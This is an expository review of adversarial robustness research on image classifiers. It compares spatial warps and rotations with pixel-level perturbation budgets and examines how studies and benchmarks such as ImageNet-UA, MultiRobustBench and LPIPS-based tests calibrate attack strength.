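In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested networks with a version of stAdv with a fixed limit of 0.05. They write that adversarial training generalises poorly to attacks not used in training, which fits Engstrom and colleagues' view better than Zhang and Wang's. They also found that a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 attacks lost some of its resistance to those attacks after further training on stAdv alone.

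Dai and colleagues say that they took the limit of 0.05 from Xiao and colleagues' original paper on stAdv. In that paper, however, 0.05 is the weight of the smoothness penalty, not a limit on movement. As a limit, it would mean 0.8 pixels in a picture 32 pixels wide if coordinates run from −1 to 1, but only 0.05 pixels if the unit is one pixel. It could therefore allow far more or far less movement than Zhang and Wang's 0.3 pixels.

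Dai and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a network's loss can differ between two attacks. For each image, take the straight-line distance between the network's scores on the unaltered picture and its scores on the permitted version that moves them furthest. Let a₁ and a₂ be the averages of this distance over a sample of n images, one for each attack. With high probability, the average losses L₁ and L₂ satisfy

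$$L_1 - L_2 \le M\,(a_1 + a_2) + D$$

M depends on the loss function, and D shrinks as n grows. If neither attack can move the scores far, the two losses must be similar. A larger budget can only loosen the bound, because it gives an attack more images to choose from. The bound does not imply that scores that are stable under pixel attacks are also stable under warps.

Dai and colleagues applied the result by penalising large changes in the scores during training. When networks were exposed to ℓ2 attacks, stAdv and a colour-changing attack in sequence, the penalty raised accuracy under the worst of the three by 5.48%.

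### What would a controlled comparison need?

A controlled comparison would start with one network design and one training recipe, and vary only the norm and size of the pixel budget in training. The recipe needs as much care as the attack because it can also affect spatial robustness. When Engstrom and colleagues removed random cropping from ordinary CIFAR-10 training, accuracy under shifts fell from 66.17% to 46.07%. That drop was larger than the one from their ordinary network to their pixel-trained network.

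Each network would then face free warps and rigid movements under the same limit on the largest pixel displacement, with the limit set at several values from zero upwards. A fine grid search can cover the rigid movements, and several different attacks can be used to find harmful warps. Results should include accuracy on unaltered pictures, so that readers can calculate the share of correctly classified pictures that stay correct under attack.

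Varying the smoothness bound γ gives a gradual transition between the two kinds of movement. At a displacement limit of 0.3 pixels, a γ of 0.6 leaves the warps unrestricted, while a γ of zero allows only uniform shifts. If the advantage of pixel training shrank as γ fell and the displacement limit stayed fixed, the kind of movement would have to be the cause.

### Rankings that flip within one study

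The ranking of networks can change even when the same researchers test them with the same search. Engstrom and colleagues trained some networks on random rotations and shifts from the range they later tested, and others on a wider range. The table gives accuracies under grid search, which used the same limits for every network on a given dataset.

| Images | Training | Both movements | Shifts only | Rotations only |
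|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | random, ±30° and 3 pixels | 58.90% | 79.01% | 76.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | random, ±40° and 4 pixels | 61.69% | 77.42% | 76.80% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 31.42% | 60.42% | 44.98% |
| ImageNet | random, ±30° and 24 pixels | 32.90% | 45.72% | 47.25% |

On CIFAR-10, training on the wider range improves accuracy against combined movements but lowers it against shifts alone, even though that range includes larger shifts. The gaps are small enough that another training run might change them, but the same pattern appears when training uses the worst of ten random movements. The network trained on the wider range then has higher accuracy on combined movements (71.15% versus 69.17%) and lower accuracy on shifts alone (82.15% versus 83.01%).

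The reversal is much larger on ImageNet. Training on random movements puts the network 1.5 points ahead under the combined budget but almost 15 points behind on shifts. Part of that deficit comes from its accuracy on unaltered pictures, which is 10 points lower.

### Training on pixel attacks, warps or both

Zhang and Wang compared all three kinds of training on CIFAR-10. In their 20-step tests, the pixel attack had a budget of 8 colour levels, the warp had a budget of 0.3 pixels, and the joint attack could use both in full.

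| Training attack | Steps in training | Unaltered | Pixel attack | Warp | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Pixel | several | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
| Warp | several | 91.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
| Joint | several | 76.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |
| Pixel | one | 91.1% | 58.4% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Warp | one | 94.1% | 35.8% | 65.7% | 30.5% |
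| Joint | one | 92.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

Among the networks trained with several steps, the warp-trained one is the most accurate under warps, and the joint-trained one is the most accurate under the other two attacks. The pixel-trained network is 26 points more accurate than the warp-trained one under pixel attacks but 25 points less accurate under warps. In these results, training against either pixel attacks or warps also gives some protection against the other. Warp training, for example, raises accuracy under pixel attacks from 0.0% to 18.7%.

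The better results in the one-step rows are less reliable, because the joint network's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 52.7% when the pixel attack took 100 steps. Some of the joint networks' advantage may also come from longer training. Zhang and Wang trained for 300 passes through the data when they included spatial attacks, compared with 100 for multi-step pixel training.

In their results on other datasets, the ranking reverses by smaller margins. On SVHN, Bilateral, a one-step pixel training method that also alters the labels, beats multi-step pixel training under pixel attacks by 55.1% to 47.9% but trails under warps by 75.5% to 76.7%. On CIFAR-100, it leads under pixel attacks by 25.4% to 22.6% and trails under warps by 23.6% to 24.6%.

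### Why a curve says more than one point

A curve of accuracy against budget shows the budget at which one network becomes more accurate than another. The multi-step results above give two points on each network's curve under warps.

| Training | No movement | 0.3 pixels | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 0.1% | 95.5 points |
| Pixel | 85.7% | 45.6% | 40.1 points |
| Warp | 91.0% | 70.8% | 20.2 points |
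| Joint | 76.4% | 60.2% | 16.2 points |

The ordinary network has the highest accuracy at a budget of zero and the lowest at 0.3 pixels, so its curve must cross all the others between those budgets. If the curves were straight, it would cross the pixel-trained network's at about 0.05 pixels, and the two would look equally robust in a test at that budget. Real curves bend, so we cannot locate the crossing from these two points alone.

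Zhang and Wang found that the accuracy of a pixel-trained network fell considerably even at displacement budgets of 0.5 pixels or less. They also compared several networks over a range of attack budgets. They report that the joint network stayed more accurate than the others and remained reasonably robust at budgets away from the one used in its training. This matters because a network could do well at its training budget and fail just beyond it.

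The best training budget need not equal the test budget either. Under the 20-step pixel attack at 8 colour levels, a joint network trained at 2 levels and 0.1 pixels scored 68.7%, while one trained at 8 levels and 0.3 pixels scored 64.0%. The first network still scored 67.5% when the attack ran for 100 steps. That score may overstate its robustness, since the best network on RobustBench's 2020 page reached 65.87% under the stronger AutoAttack.

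Engstrom and colleagues plotted accuracy against the pixel budget, first with no movement and then with rotations and shifts added. Combining the two attacks reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate losses. Zhang and Wang's pixel-trained network behaves similarly under warps. The pixel attack lowers its accuracy by 40.8 percentage points and the warp lowers it by 40.1. The joint attack leaves 11.6% accuracy, compared with the 4.8% that would remain if the losses simply added up.

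### What does it cost to resist both attacks?

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on whichever attack was worse for each picture, a pixel attack or a rotation with a shift. They fixed the spatial budget at ±30° and ±3 pixels. On CIFAR-10, with a pixel budget of 4/255, networks trained on one attack alone reached 71.0% accuracy under pixel attacks and about 83% under rotations and shifts. If the two goals did not conflict, a single network could withstand both attacks on up to 71.0% of the pictures, but the best network they trained reached 65.7%. On MNIST, with a pixel budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the upper limit was 91.4% and the best network reached 83.8%.

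They also prove that a conflict is unavoidable in a simple artificial task with two classes. One pixel gives a strong hint about the class, and d others each give a weak hint of average size η = α/√d, with noise of standard deviation 1. With α = 2 and d = 1,024, each weak hint is only 0.0625, but adding up all the weak pixels gives the right answer 97.7% of the time, as does reading the strong pixel alone.

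A pixel attack of size 2η = 0.125 reverses all the weak hints and barely affects the strong one. A shift hides the strong pixel among the others and leaves the weak hints intact. A classifier therefore has to rely on different information to resist each attack. If the attacker can move the strong pixel to N places, the classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

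The last term shrinks as N grows. Shifts of up to 3 whole pixels in each direction give N = 49. The bound is close to the 50% error of guessing when the spatial budget is large, but it may rule out nothing when the budget is very small. Real photographs contain more varied information than the inputs in this task, and the measured drop of 5 to 8 points is much smaller.

Whether a model counts as robust to both pixel and spatial attacks also depends on how the attacker may combine them. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who uses part of each budget, for example half the pixel budget with rotations of up to 15° and shifts of up to 1.5 pixels. These combined attacks lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 83.8% to 62.6% for the MNIST network. Zhang and Wang allow a stronger joint attacker, which can use both budgets in full.

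A model can resist rotations and shifts without losing accuracy on unaltered pictures. Yang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the best predictor for the worst rotation or shift is also the best for unaltered pictures, provided that these movements never change the correct label. Engstrom and colleagues' results come close to this. Training on the worst of ten movements changed accuracy on unaltered pictures from 92.62% to 91.34% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.96% to 76.14% on ImageNet. Training against pixel changes lowered it to 80.21% on CIFAR-10.

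### Combining several budgets into one score

*Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, by Sun and colleagues, looks for networks on the Pareto front, where no kind of accuracy can improve without another getting worse. Their method weights four training losses: one each for unaltered pictures, pixel attacks, warps and the six-number attack. At each step it recalculates the weights to keep the weighted losses as similar as possible, while holding the total for the three attacks at a chosen level.

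Each network's rank depends on the sum of its gains over an ordinary network under the three attacks. The table gives the networks' CIFAR-10 scores, and its last column leaves the six-number attack out of the sum.

| Training | Pixel attack | Warp | Six-number attack | Total gain | Gain without six-number attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.82% | 9.34% | 57.28% | 0 | 0 |
| Pixel | 70.24% | 72.29% | 18.94% | 94.0 | 132.4 |
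| Worst of the three attacks | 52.04% | 85.31% | 40.06% | 110.0 | 127.2 |
| Average of the three attacks | 49.68% | 79.88% | 64.98% | 127.1 | 119.4 |
| Pareto | 51.65% | 80.38% | 66.36% | 131.0 | 121.9 |

Pareto training ranks first when the total includes all three attacks, but pixel training ranks first when it includes only pixel attacks and warps. The total gives equal weight to a point gained against a warp of a fraction of a pixel and a point gained against a shift of several pixels. Under average training, doubling the pixel budget to 16/255 and using larger steps raises the pixel score from 49.68% to 64.11% but lowers the score under the six-number attack from 64.98% to 51.36%.

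*MultiRobustBench* (2023), a public leaderboard that includes stAdv among many attacks, ranks models separately by average-case and worst-case performance. In the average, a model's strength against one attack can offset its weakness against another, while the worst-case score depends on the attack that does the most damage at its chosen budget.

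## How large should a spatial budget be, and can it be matched to a pixel budget?

Researchers justify the size of a spatial budget by arguing that people do not notice the change, that the correct label stays the same, or that the movement happens when the system is in use. For the same image, these reasons can lead to rotation limits as far apart as 2° and 180°. None of them determines how a movement of 0.3 pixels compares with a change of 8/255 in pixel value. Researchers have tried to match spatial and pixel budgets by their effect on trained networks, by how visible the changes are, and by a single distance that covers both.

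### Reasons for choosing a limit

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) defines an allowed set based on visibility. The attacker may submit any x′ with d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*, where d* measures how different two pictures look to people and ε* is the point at which people begin to notice a difference. This threshold can vary from picture to picture. The paper contrasts this set with a larger one, which allows any altered picture that people and the classifier label differently. A patch stuck over part of a photograph is easy to see but may leave the correct class unchanged, so only the larger set can include it.

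For a handwritten 6, a limit based on visibility would be a few degrees, because most people can see that the digit has moved when it is turned by 20°. They still read it as a 6 at 20° but as a 9 at 180°, so a limit based on the label could be anything up to the angle at which readers start to disagree. A 0 has no such angle, but a single limit for all ten digits has to be small enough for the digits that become ambiguous with the least rotation.

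For a tilted camera, the limit depends on how people mount or hold it. A camera on a wall bracket may slip by 2°, while someone holding a phone can easily turn it by 90°. Movements that occur in use can even change the label. If someone photographs a page upside down, every 6 on it looks like a 9, and a classifier given only the digit cannot determine which one the writer meant.

| Reason for the limit | Handwritten 6 | Photograph of a dog |
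|---|---|---|
| Looks unchanged | a few degrees | a few degrees |
| Correct label unchanged | well below 180° | any angle |
| Happens in use | how crookedly people write or scan | how far the camera tilts |

Limits based on how a system is used, such as the bank angles that Theau and Ducoffe took from flight conditions, suit accidental distortions better than deliberate attacks. Someone who can edit the image file can move every pixel in its own direction, which no camera does. Attackers may not care whether their changes are visible, either. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) includes changes that people can see, because real attackers also make visible changes.

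### The human study of stAdv

Xiao and colleagues tested whether people could tell stAdv's warped pictures from the originals. They altered 600 photographs from an ImageNet-compatible collection and recruited paid participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each trial, a participant saw a photograph and its altered version side by side for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Each participant could do at most 50 trials, and each pair received about five judgements.

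In 2,740 judgements from 93 people, participants chose the altered picture 47.01% of the time, with a margin of ±1.96%. If nobody could see a difference, the expected figure would be 50%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the pictures are almost indistinguishable from natural ones. "Almost" is justified, because the margin is about the size of a 95% interval for this many judgements, and the range of 45.05% to 48.97% does not include 50%. We would expect this result if people spotted the altered picture in 6% of trials and guessed in the rest.

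We cannot set a limit from this study because it tested only one version of each picture, with the smallest deformation that the researchers could find. The root-mean-square arrow length on this collection was 0.000211, with no unit given. If coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the picture, that is about 0.03 pixels in a photograph 299 pixels wide. We would need to test several sizes to find the point at which people begin to notice. The result would also depend on what participants are asked. A photograph shifted by ten pixels looks as realistic as the original, so participants could rate it as realistic even if they saw that it had moved.

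### Matching budgets by their effect on trained networks

No fixed rate converts displacement into colour levels, so Kang and colleagues treat two limits as equally strong if networks trained to resist them do equally well. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, tests networks against attacks they were not trained on. The benchmark uses ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, and has a CIFAR-10 counterpart.

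They choose the sizes for each attack in five steps:

1. Train networks of one fixed design on the attack, using several training sizes. For each test size ε, record the highest accuracy that any of them reaches. This is the adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), for attack A.
2. Find the largest size that does almost no harm. On ImageNet-100, this means an accuracy within 3 points of the 87% reached without an attack.
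3. Find the smallest size that either lowers accuracy below 25% or produces pictures that confuse people.
4. Calculate the ATA at sizes between these two, doubling the size each time.
5. Choose the six sizes whose accuracies come closest, in order, to those for pixel changes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels. "Closest" means the smallest sum of absolute differences.

The thresholds in steps 2 and 3 are for ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes, they stopped increasing the size when accuracy fell below 40%.

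The warping attack Elastic is a modified version of stAdv with an explicit limit. The table pairs pixel limits on CIFAR-10 with the Elastic limits that gave nearly the same accuracy in 2019.

| Pixel limit | Accuracy | Elastic limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 87.8% | 0.125 pixels | 87.4% |
| 4 levels | 81.6% | 0.25 pixels | 81.3% |
| 8 levels | 71.3% | 0.5 pixels | 72.1% |
| 16 levels | 46.5% | 2 pixels | 45.4% |

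For colour limits up to 8 levels, each level corresponds to about a sixteenth of a pixel of displacement, so a displacement limit of 0.3 pixels matches a colour limit of about 5 levels. Above 8 levels, the matching displacement grows faster, and doubling the colour limit from 8 to 16 levels quadruples it.

On ImageNet-100, a pixel budget of 8 levels gave an accuracy of 66.9%, between the 75.6% for Elastic at 4 pixels and the 57.0% at 8 pixels. The matching displacement in pixels is therefore roughly ten times as long as on CIFAR-10. As a share of image width, the two are much closer, at 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and between 1.8% and 3.6% on ImageNet-100. Anyone who used the CIFAR-10 displacement in pixels on larger photographs would test far too small a warp.

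These matches apply to smooth warps. The attack chooses a field of arrows whose horizontal and vertical parts stay within the limit, then smooths it with a Gaussian filter, which has a standard deviation of about 3 pixels for a 224-pixel picture. Smoothing preserves the length of arrows that all point the same way, but shrinks arrows with random directions to about a tenth of their length. After smoothing, the horizontal or vertical parts of neighbouring arrows can differ by at most about 0.27 times the limit. Elastic at 0.5 pixels is therefore a weaker attack than a free warp with the same limit, and a free warp would probably match a pixel budget of 8 levels at a shorter displacement.

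Kang and colleagues combine a network's results at the six sizes into one score for each attack, which they call UAR:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the tested network's accuracy. For Elastic on ImageNet-100, the six sizes are 0.25, 0.5, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels, and the accuracies in the denominator add up to 402.3. A network with accuracies of 80%, 70%, 50%, 20%, 5% and 0% would have a total of 225 and a score of 56. A score of 100 means the network does as well overall as networks trained on that attack. The benchmark's final score, mUAR, is the average score over Elastic and five other attacks: an ℓ1 pixel attack, changes to JPEG-compressed data, and artificial fog, snow and noise patterns.

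Testing an attack at several sizes avoids the false impression that a single weak test can give. One network trained on ℓ2 pixel attacks seemed to resist Elastic well at small sizes but failed at large ones. The combined score also showed that training on larger pixel budgets can reduce robustness to other attacks. When the training budget rose from 4 to 16 levels, the score against the ℓ∞ attack rose from 72.1 to 89.1, while the average over the six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5.

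### Does the match depend on the reference networks?

How a spatial budget compares with a pixel budget can depend heavily on which network is attacked. On Zhang and Wang's pixel-trained network, a pixel budget of 8 levels and a spatial budget of 0.3 pixels look about equally strong, with accuracies of 44.9% and 45.6%. But their warp-trained network reached 70.8% at 0.3 pixels. If we compare each attack on the network trained to resist it, as Kang and colleagues do, 0.3 pixels is a much weaker budget than 8 levels.

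Jordan and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with a longer displacement. Their pixel-trained network kept 38.14% accuracy under changes of 8 levels, while their warp-trained network kept 23.90% when each component of a displacement could reach 1.6 pixels. Together, these results suggest that 8 levels correspond to between 0.3 and 1.6 pixels on CIFAR-10, a range that includes Kang and colleagues' match of 0.5 pixels. The agreement is only rough because the three studies used different network designs and smoothed their warps differently.

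A match between a spatial budget and a pixel budget found on one kind of network does not carry over to another. In Kang and colleagues' benchmark, the ℓ∞ and Elastic attacks, at the sizes used, were close in strength against adversarially trained networks. But a ResNet-50 without adversarial training resisted Elastic's warps far better than the ℓ∞ attack, scoring 24.9 against Elastic and 2.7 against ℓ∞.

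The reference accuracy also depends on how well the reference networks were trained. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on stAdv with the same limit they used in testing, and its accuracy under stAdv was 53.9%. When they doubled the limit only in training, accuracy rose to 76.1%. The attack would seem much stronger with the first network as the reference than with the second. Kang and colleagues guard against this by training against attacks of several sizes, but they can't rule out that a better training method would change the match.

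Calibrating on a small set of reference networks can also overstate how strong an attack is on other networks. Croce and colleagues warned in 2020 that researchers had tested so many new ℓ∞ attacks on the same few public networks that some attacks might have become fitted to them. Kang and colleagues use one network design per dataset and recommend that others keep their published reference values, even when testing a different design. This makes scores comparable, but the match between budgets still depends on what two designs could achieve in 2019.

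### Matching budgets by visible difference

Another approach is to choose spatial and pixel limits at which people notice the changes equally often. Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs of ImageNet-100 pictures. Participants saw each picture for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and then said whether the two were the same or different. When the pictures were identical, participants answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

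The table gives the results for pixel changes and stAdv. The last column gives each attack's success rate against a network trained to resist it.

| Attack | Limit | Judged "different" | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 2 levels | 7% | 30.4% |
| Pixel | 4 levels | 11% | 44.3% |
| Pixel | 8 levels | 39% | 55.7% |
| stAdv | 0.025 | 8% | 28.1% |
| stAdv | 0.05 | 17% | 34.7% |
| stAdv | 0.1 | 37% | 55.4% |

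People noticed a change of 8 levels in 39% of pairs of these photographs. The usual ImageNet budget of 4 levels is much harder to see. The changes may be so visible partly because the study attacked adversarially trained networks, which tend to fail only under larger and more structured changes.

At the largest limits, pixel changes of 8 levels and stAdv at 0.1 are almost equal in both visibility and success rate, so matching by either measure gives about the same result. The two measures agree less well at the middle limits, where people noticed stAdv more often although it succeeded less often. The ratio between matched limits also varies. People noticed pixel changes of 4 levels 11% of the time, and interpolation puts the stAdv limit with the same detection rate at about 0.03. Doubling the pixel limit from 4 to 8 levels therefore corresponds to roughly tripling the stAdv limit.

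Turning these limits into pixels is harder because Laidlaw and colleagues do not state the unit for stAdv. The unit is unlikely to be one pixel, because stAdv lowered a pixel-trained network's accuracy from 81.7% to 4.6% at a limit of 0.05, and a movement of 0.05 pixels changes a pixel by more than 4 levels only along fairly sharp edges. If coordinates run from −1 to 1, the limit of 0.1 is about 11 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. That would be more than the 4 to 8 pixels that Kang and colleagues' results suggest for 8 levels, though of the same order.

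A study like this takes thousands of judgements, so researchers also use programs that estimate visible difference. The best known is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares what happens inside an image network when it processes each picture. The calculation has three steps:

1. Feed both pictures to the network and record the activations (the intermediate values it computes) in several layers.
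2. At each position in a layer, scale the activations to a combined length of 1. Activations of (3, 4) become (0.6, 0.8), and so do activations of (6, 8). Then divide by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, so that large layers do not dominate.
3. Join all the values for a picture x into one list, φ(x), and take the straight-line distance between the two lists.

$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\varphi(x_1) - \varphi(x_2)\|_2$$

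An LPIPS budget allows every picture within a chosen LPIPS distance of the original, whether the attacker moved pixels, recoloured them or did both. Laidlaw and colleagues computed LPIPS with AlexNet and found a correlation of 0.94 between the average distance of an attack's pictures and how often people noticed the changes. This strongly supports using LPIPS as a common scale, but the correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so the distance could still be misleading for a single picture.

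Their strongest attack within such a budget, LPA, maximises

$$L(x') - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, x') - \varepsilon\big)$$

Like stAdv, the attack uses a penalty, but the penalty is zero as long as the picture stays within the limit ε. If the result lies outside the limit, the attack multiplies λ by ten and tries again, up to λ = 100. It then moves any picture still outside the limit back inside. ε therefore sets an explicit limit on the attack's strength, even though the search uses a penalty.

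Attacks with the same LPIPS limit were not equally visible. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed LPA's changes in 27% of pairs and a PGD-style attack's changes in 9%. The PGD-style attack may not have used its full budget, or LPA may have found changes that people see easily but to which LPIPS assigns too small a distance. An attack that searches for weaknesses in a classifier can also exploit weaknesses in the network used to compute LPIPS.

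An LPIPS limit also means little without the name of that network. On one set of altered CIFAR-10 pictures, the average distance was 1.13 with AlexNet and 0.88 with a ResNet-50 trained by Laidlaw and colleagues' method. If each classifier measured its own distances, every model would face a different budget, so Laidlaw and colleagues always use AlexNet when comparing models.

Jordan and colleagues used LPIPS a year earlier, along with SSIM, an older formula that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on combined pixel changes and warps, and measured the average distortion of the resulting images. They multiplied LPIPS by 1,000 and the SSIM difference by 100.

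| Pixel limit | Warp limit | Accuracy | LPIPS | SSIM difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | none | 36.09% | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| none | 1.6 pixels | 24.30% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 8 levels | 0.4 pixels | 22.81% | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| 8 levels | 1.6 pixels | 9.74% | 4.13 | 2.75 |

By both LPIPS and SSIM, warps of up to 1.6 pixels distort images about twice as much as pixel changes of up to 8 levels. If distortion grew in proportion to displacement, a pixel budget of 8 levels would match a spatial budget of about 0.9 pixels by LPIPS and 0.8 pixels by SSIM. Both are somewhat larger than the 0.5 pixels from Kang and colleagues' method. These estimates rest entirely on the two formulas, as Jordan and colleagues did not run their own human study.

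The third row shows why average distortion differs from a budget. Allowing 0.4 pixels of movement in addition to 8 levels of pixel change enlarges the set of permitted pictures, yet the average distortion fell because the attacker could fool the network with changes that were less visible. In a separate test that searched for the smallest LPIPS distance, adding movement to pixel changes reduced the distance by about a third.

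A shared perceptual budget can be useful in training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on attacks within an LPIPS limit and another on ℓ∞ pixel attacks. In their 2020 tests, the LPIPS-trained network was 64.5% accurate under stAdv, compared with 4.8% for the pixel-trained one. It was less accurate than the pixel-trained network under pixel changes of 8 levels (28.7% versus 49.0%) and on unaltered pictures (71.6% versus 86.8%).

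### One distance for moving and recolouring

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, use a distance that can be computed without a neural network. It is the least work needed to turn one image into another by moving brightness between pixels, where the work of each move is the amount of brightness multiplied by the distance it travels.

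They first scale each picture so that its pixel values add up to 1. Let Π_ij be the amount of light that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and C_ij the cost of that journey per unit of light. The Wasserstein distance between pictures x and y is

$$d_W(x, y) = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, C_{ij} \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \;\; \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = y_j$$

The two conditions require all the light in x to be rearranged to form y. With distance measured in pixels, a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the light by one pixel, or 1% of it by ten pixels. The set of permitted pictures is convex, an advantage over the sets that warps produce.

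Wong and colleagues use a six-pixel picture to show how a Wasserstein ball differs from the pixel ε-ball. Shifting the picture by one pixel is a small change in Wasserstein distance but the largest possible change in ℓ∞ distance. Turning the whole picture slightly greyer is a small change in ℓ∞ distance, but under Wasserstein distance it requires moving light halfway across the picture. The formula gives the following distances for some changes to a 32 × 32 greyscale picture.

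| Change | Largest change in a pixel | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| A white dot on black moves 1 pixel | 255 levels | 1.0 |
| A black dot on white moves 1 pixel | 255 levels | 0.001 |
| White half darkens, black half brightens | 8 levels | 0.50 |
| Columns of a mid-grey picture gain and lose light in turn | 8 levels | 0.03 |

In the last two rows, the pixel change is the same but the distance differs by a factor of sixteen. Fine noise produces a small distance because light only has to move to the next column, while a broad change in brightness produces a large one. A uniform shift of 0.3 pixels produces a distance of at most 0.3, so depending on the picture, its distance can be larger or smaller than that of a pixel change of 8 levels. There is therefore no fixed conversion between the two budgets, even when the same distance is used for both.

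The first two rows show a more serious problem for a spatial budget. The pictures are photographic negatives of each other and the movement is the same, but the first uses a thousand times as much of the budget because all of its light moves, while hardly any moves in the second. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker could move the black dot anywhere in the picture but could shift only a tenth of the white dot's light by one pixel. The attacker also can't make the whole picture brighter, since no light may be added or removed, but can produce pictures that no warp can, for example by gathering the light of two pixels into one.

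In the 2019 tests, a budget of 0.1 lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. The accuracy of a network with certified protection against ℓ∞ changes fell only from 66% to 61%. A network trained on Wasserstein attacks had 80.7% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 76% under attack.

These accuracies may be too high, because the attack did not use its whole budget. PGD's move back inside the budget is slow to calculate exactly for a Wasserstein distance, so Wong and colleagues used an approximation that always ends inside the budget. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) checked this approximation with budgets of 0.5 and 1.0, and found that the pictures ended up much closer to the original than the budget allowed, which made the attack considerably weaker than it could have been. An attack with a stated limit of 0.1 may therefore have stayed well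 below that limit.

### How benchmarks set spatial strength

The benchmarks that include spatial attacks choose their strengths in different ways.

| Benchmark | Spatial attack | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, ImageNet-100 | Elastic | six, from 0.25 to 16 pixels, matched by effect |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, ImageNet-100 | stAdv | one, 0.05, similar in visibility to the other attacks |
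| *MultiRobustBench* | spatial transformations | 20 per attack type |

In 2023, *MultiRobustBench* tested 16 defended models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks. Average performance had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst attack. Both results depend on which strengths are chosen. Adding a very large warp can only lower the worst-case score, while adding several very small ones raises the average. Testing 20 strengths is much more informative than testing one, but a score that combines attack types still depends on whether the warps and the pixel changes cover comparable ranges.

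The union accuracy that Laidlaw and colleagues report also depends on the limit set for each attack. It is the share of pictures on which the network withstands all five attacks, including pixel changes, stAdv and recolouring. On ImageNet-100, their best network reached 32.5%, while one trained on ℓ2 pixel attacks reached 12.3%. Matching the attacks by visibility makes the result less likely to depend mainly on one attack with an excessive limit. However, the match was loose. At the limits they used, people noticed the recolouring attack in 42% of pairs, stAdv in 17% and the ℓ∞ attack in 11%.

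RobustBench, a benchmark by Croce and colleagues, avoids the matching problem by keeping different budgets in separate rankings. But a model can rank first in any of its four tracks without being tested against rotation, translation or warping.
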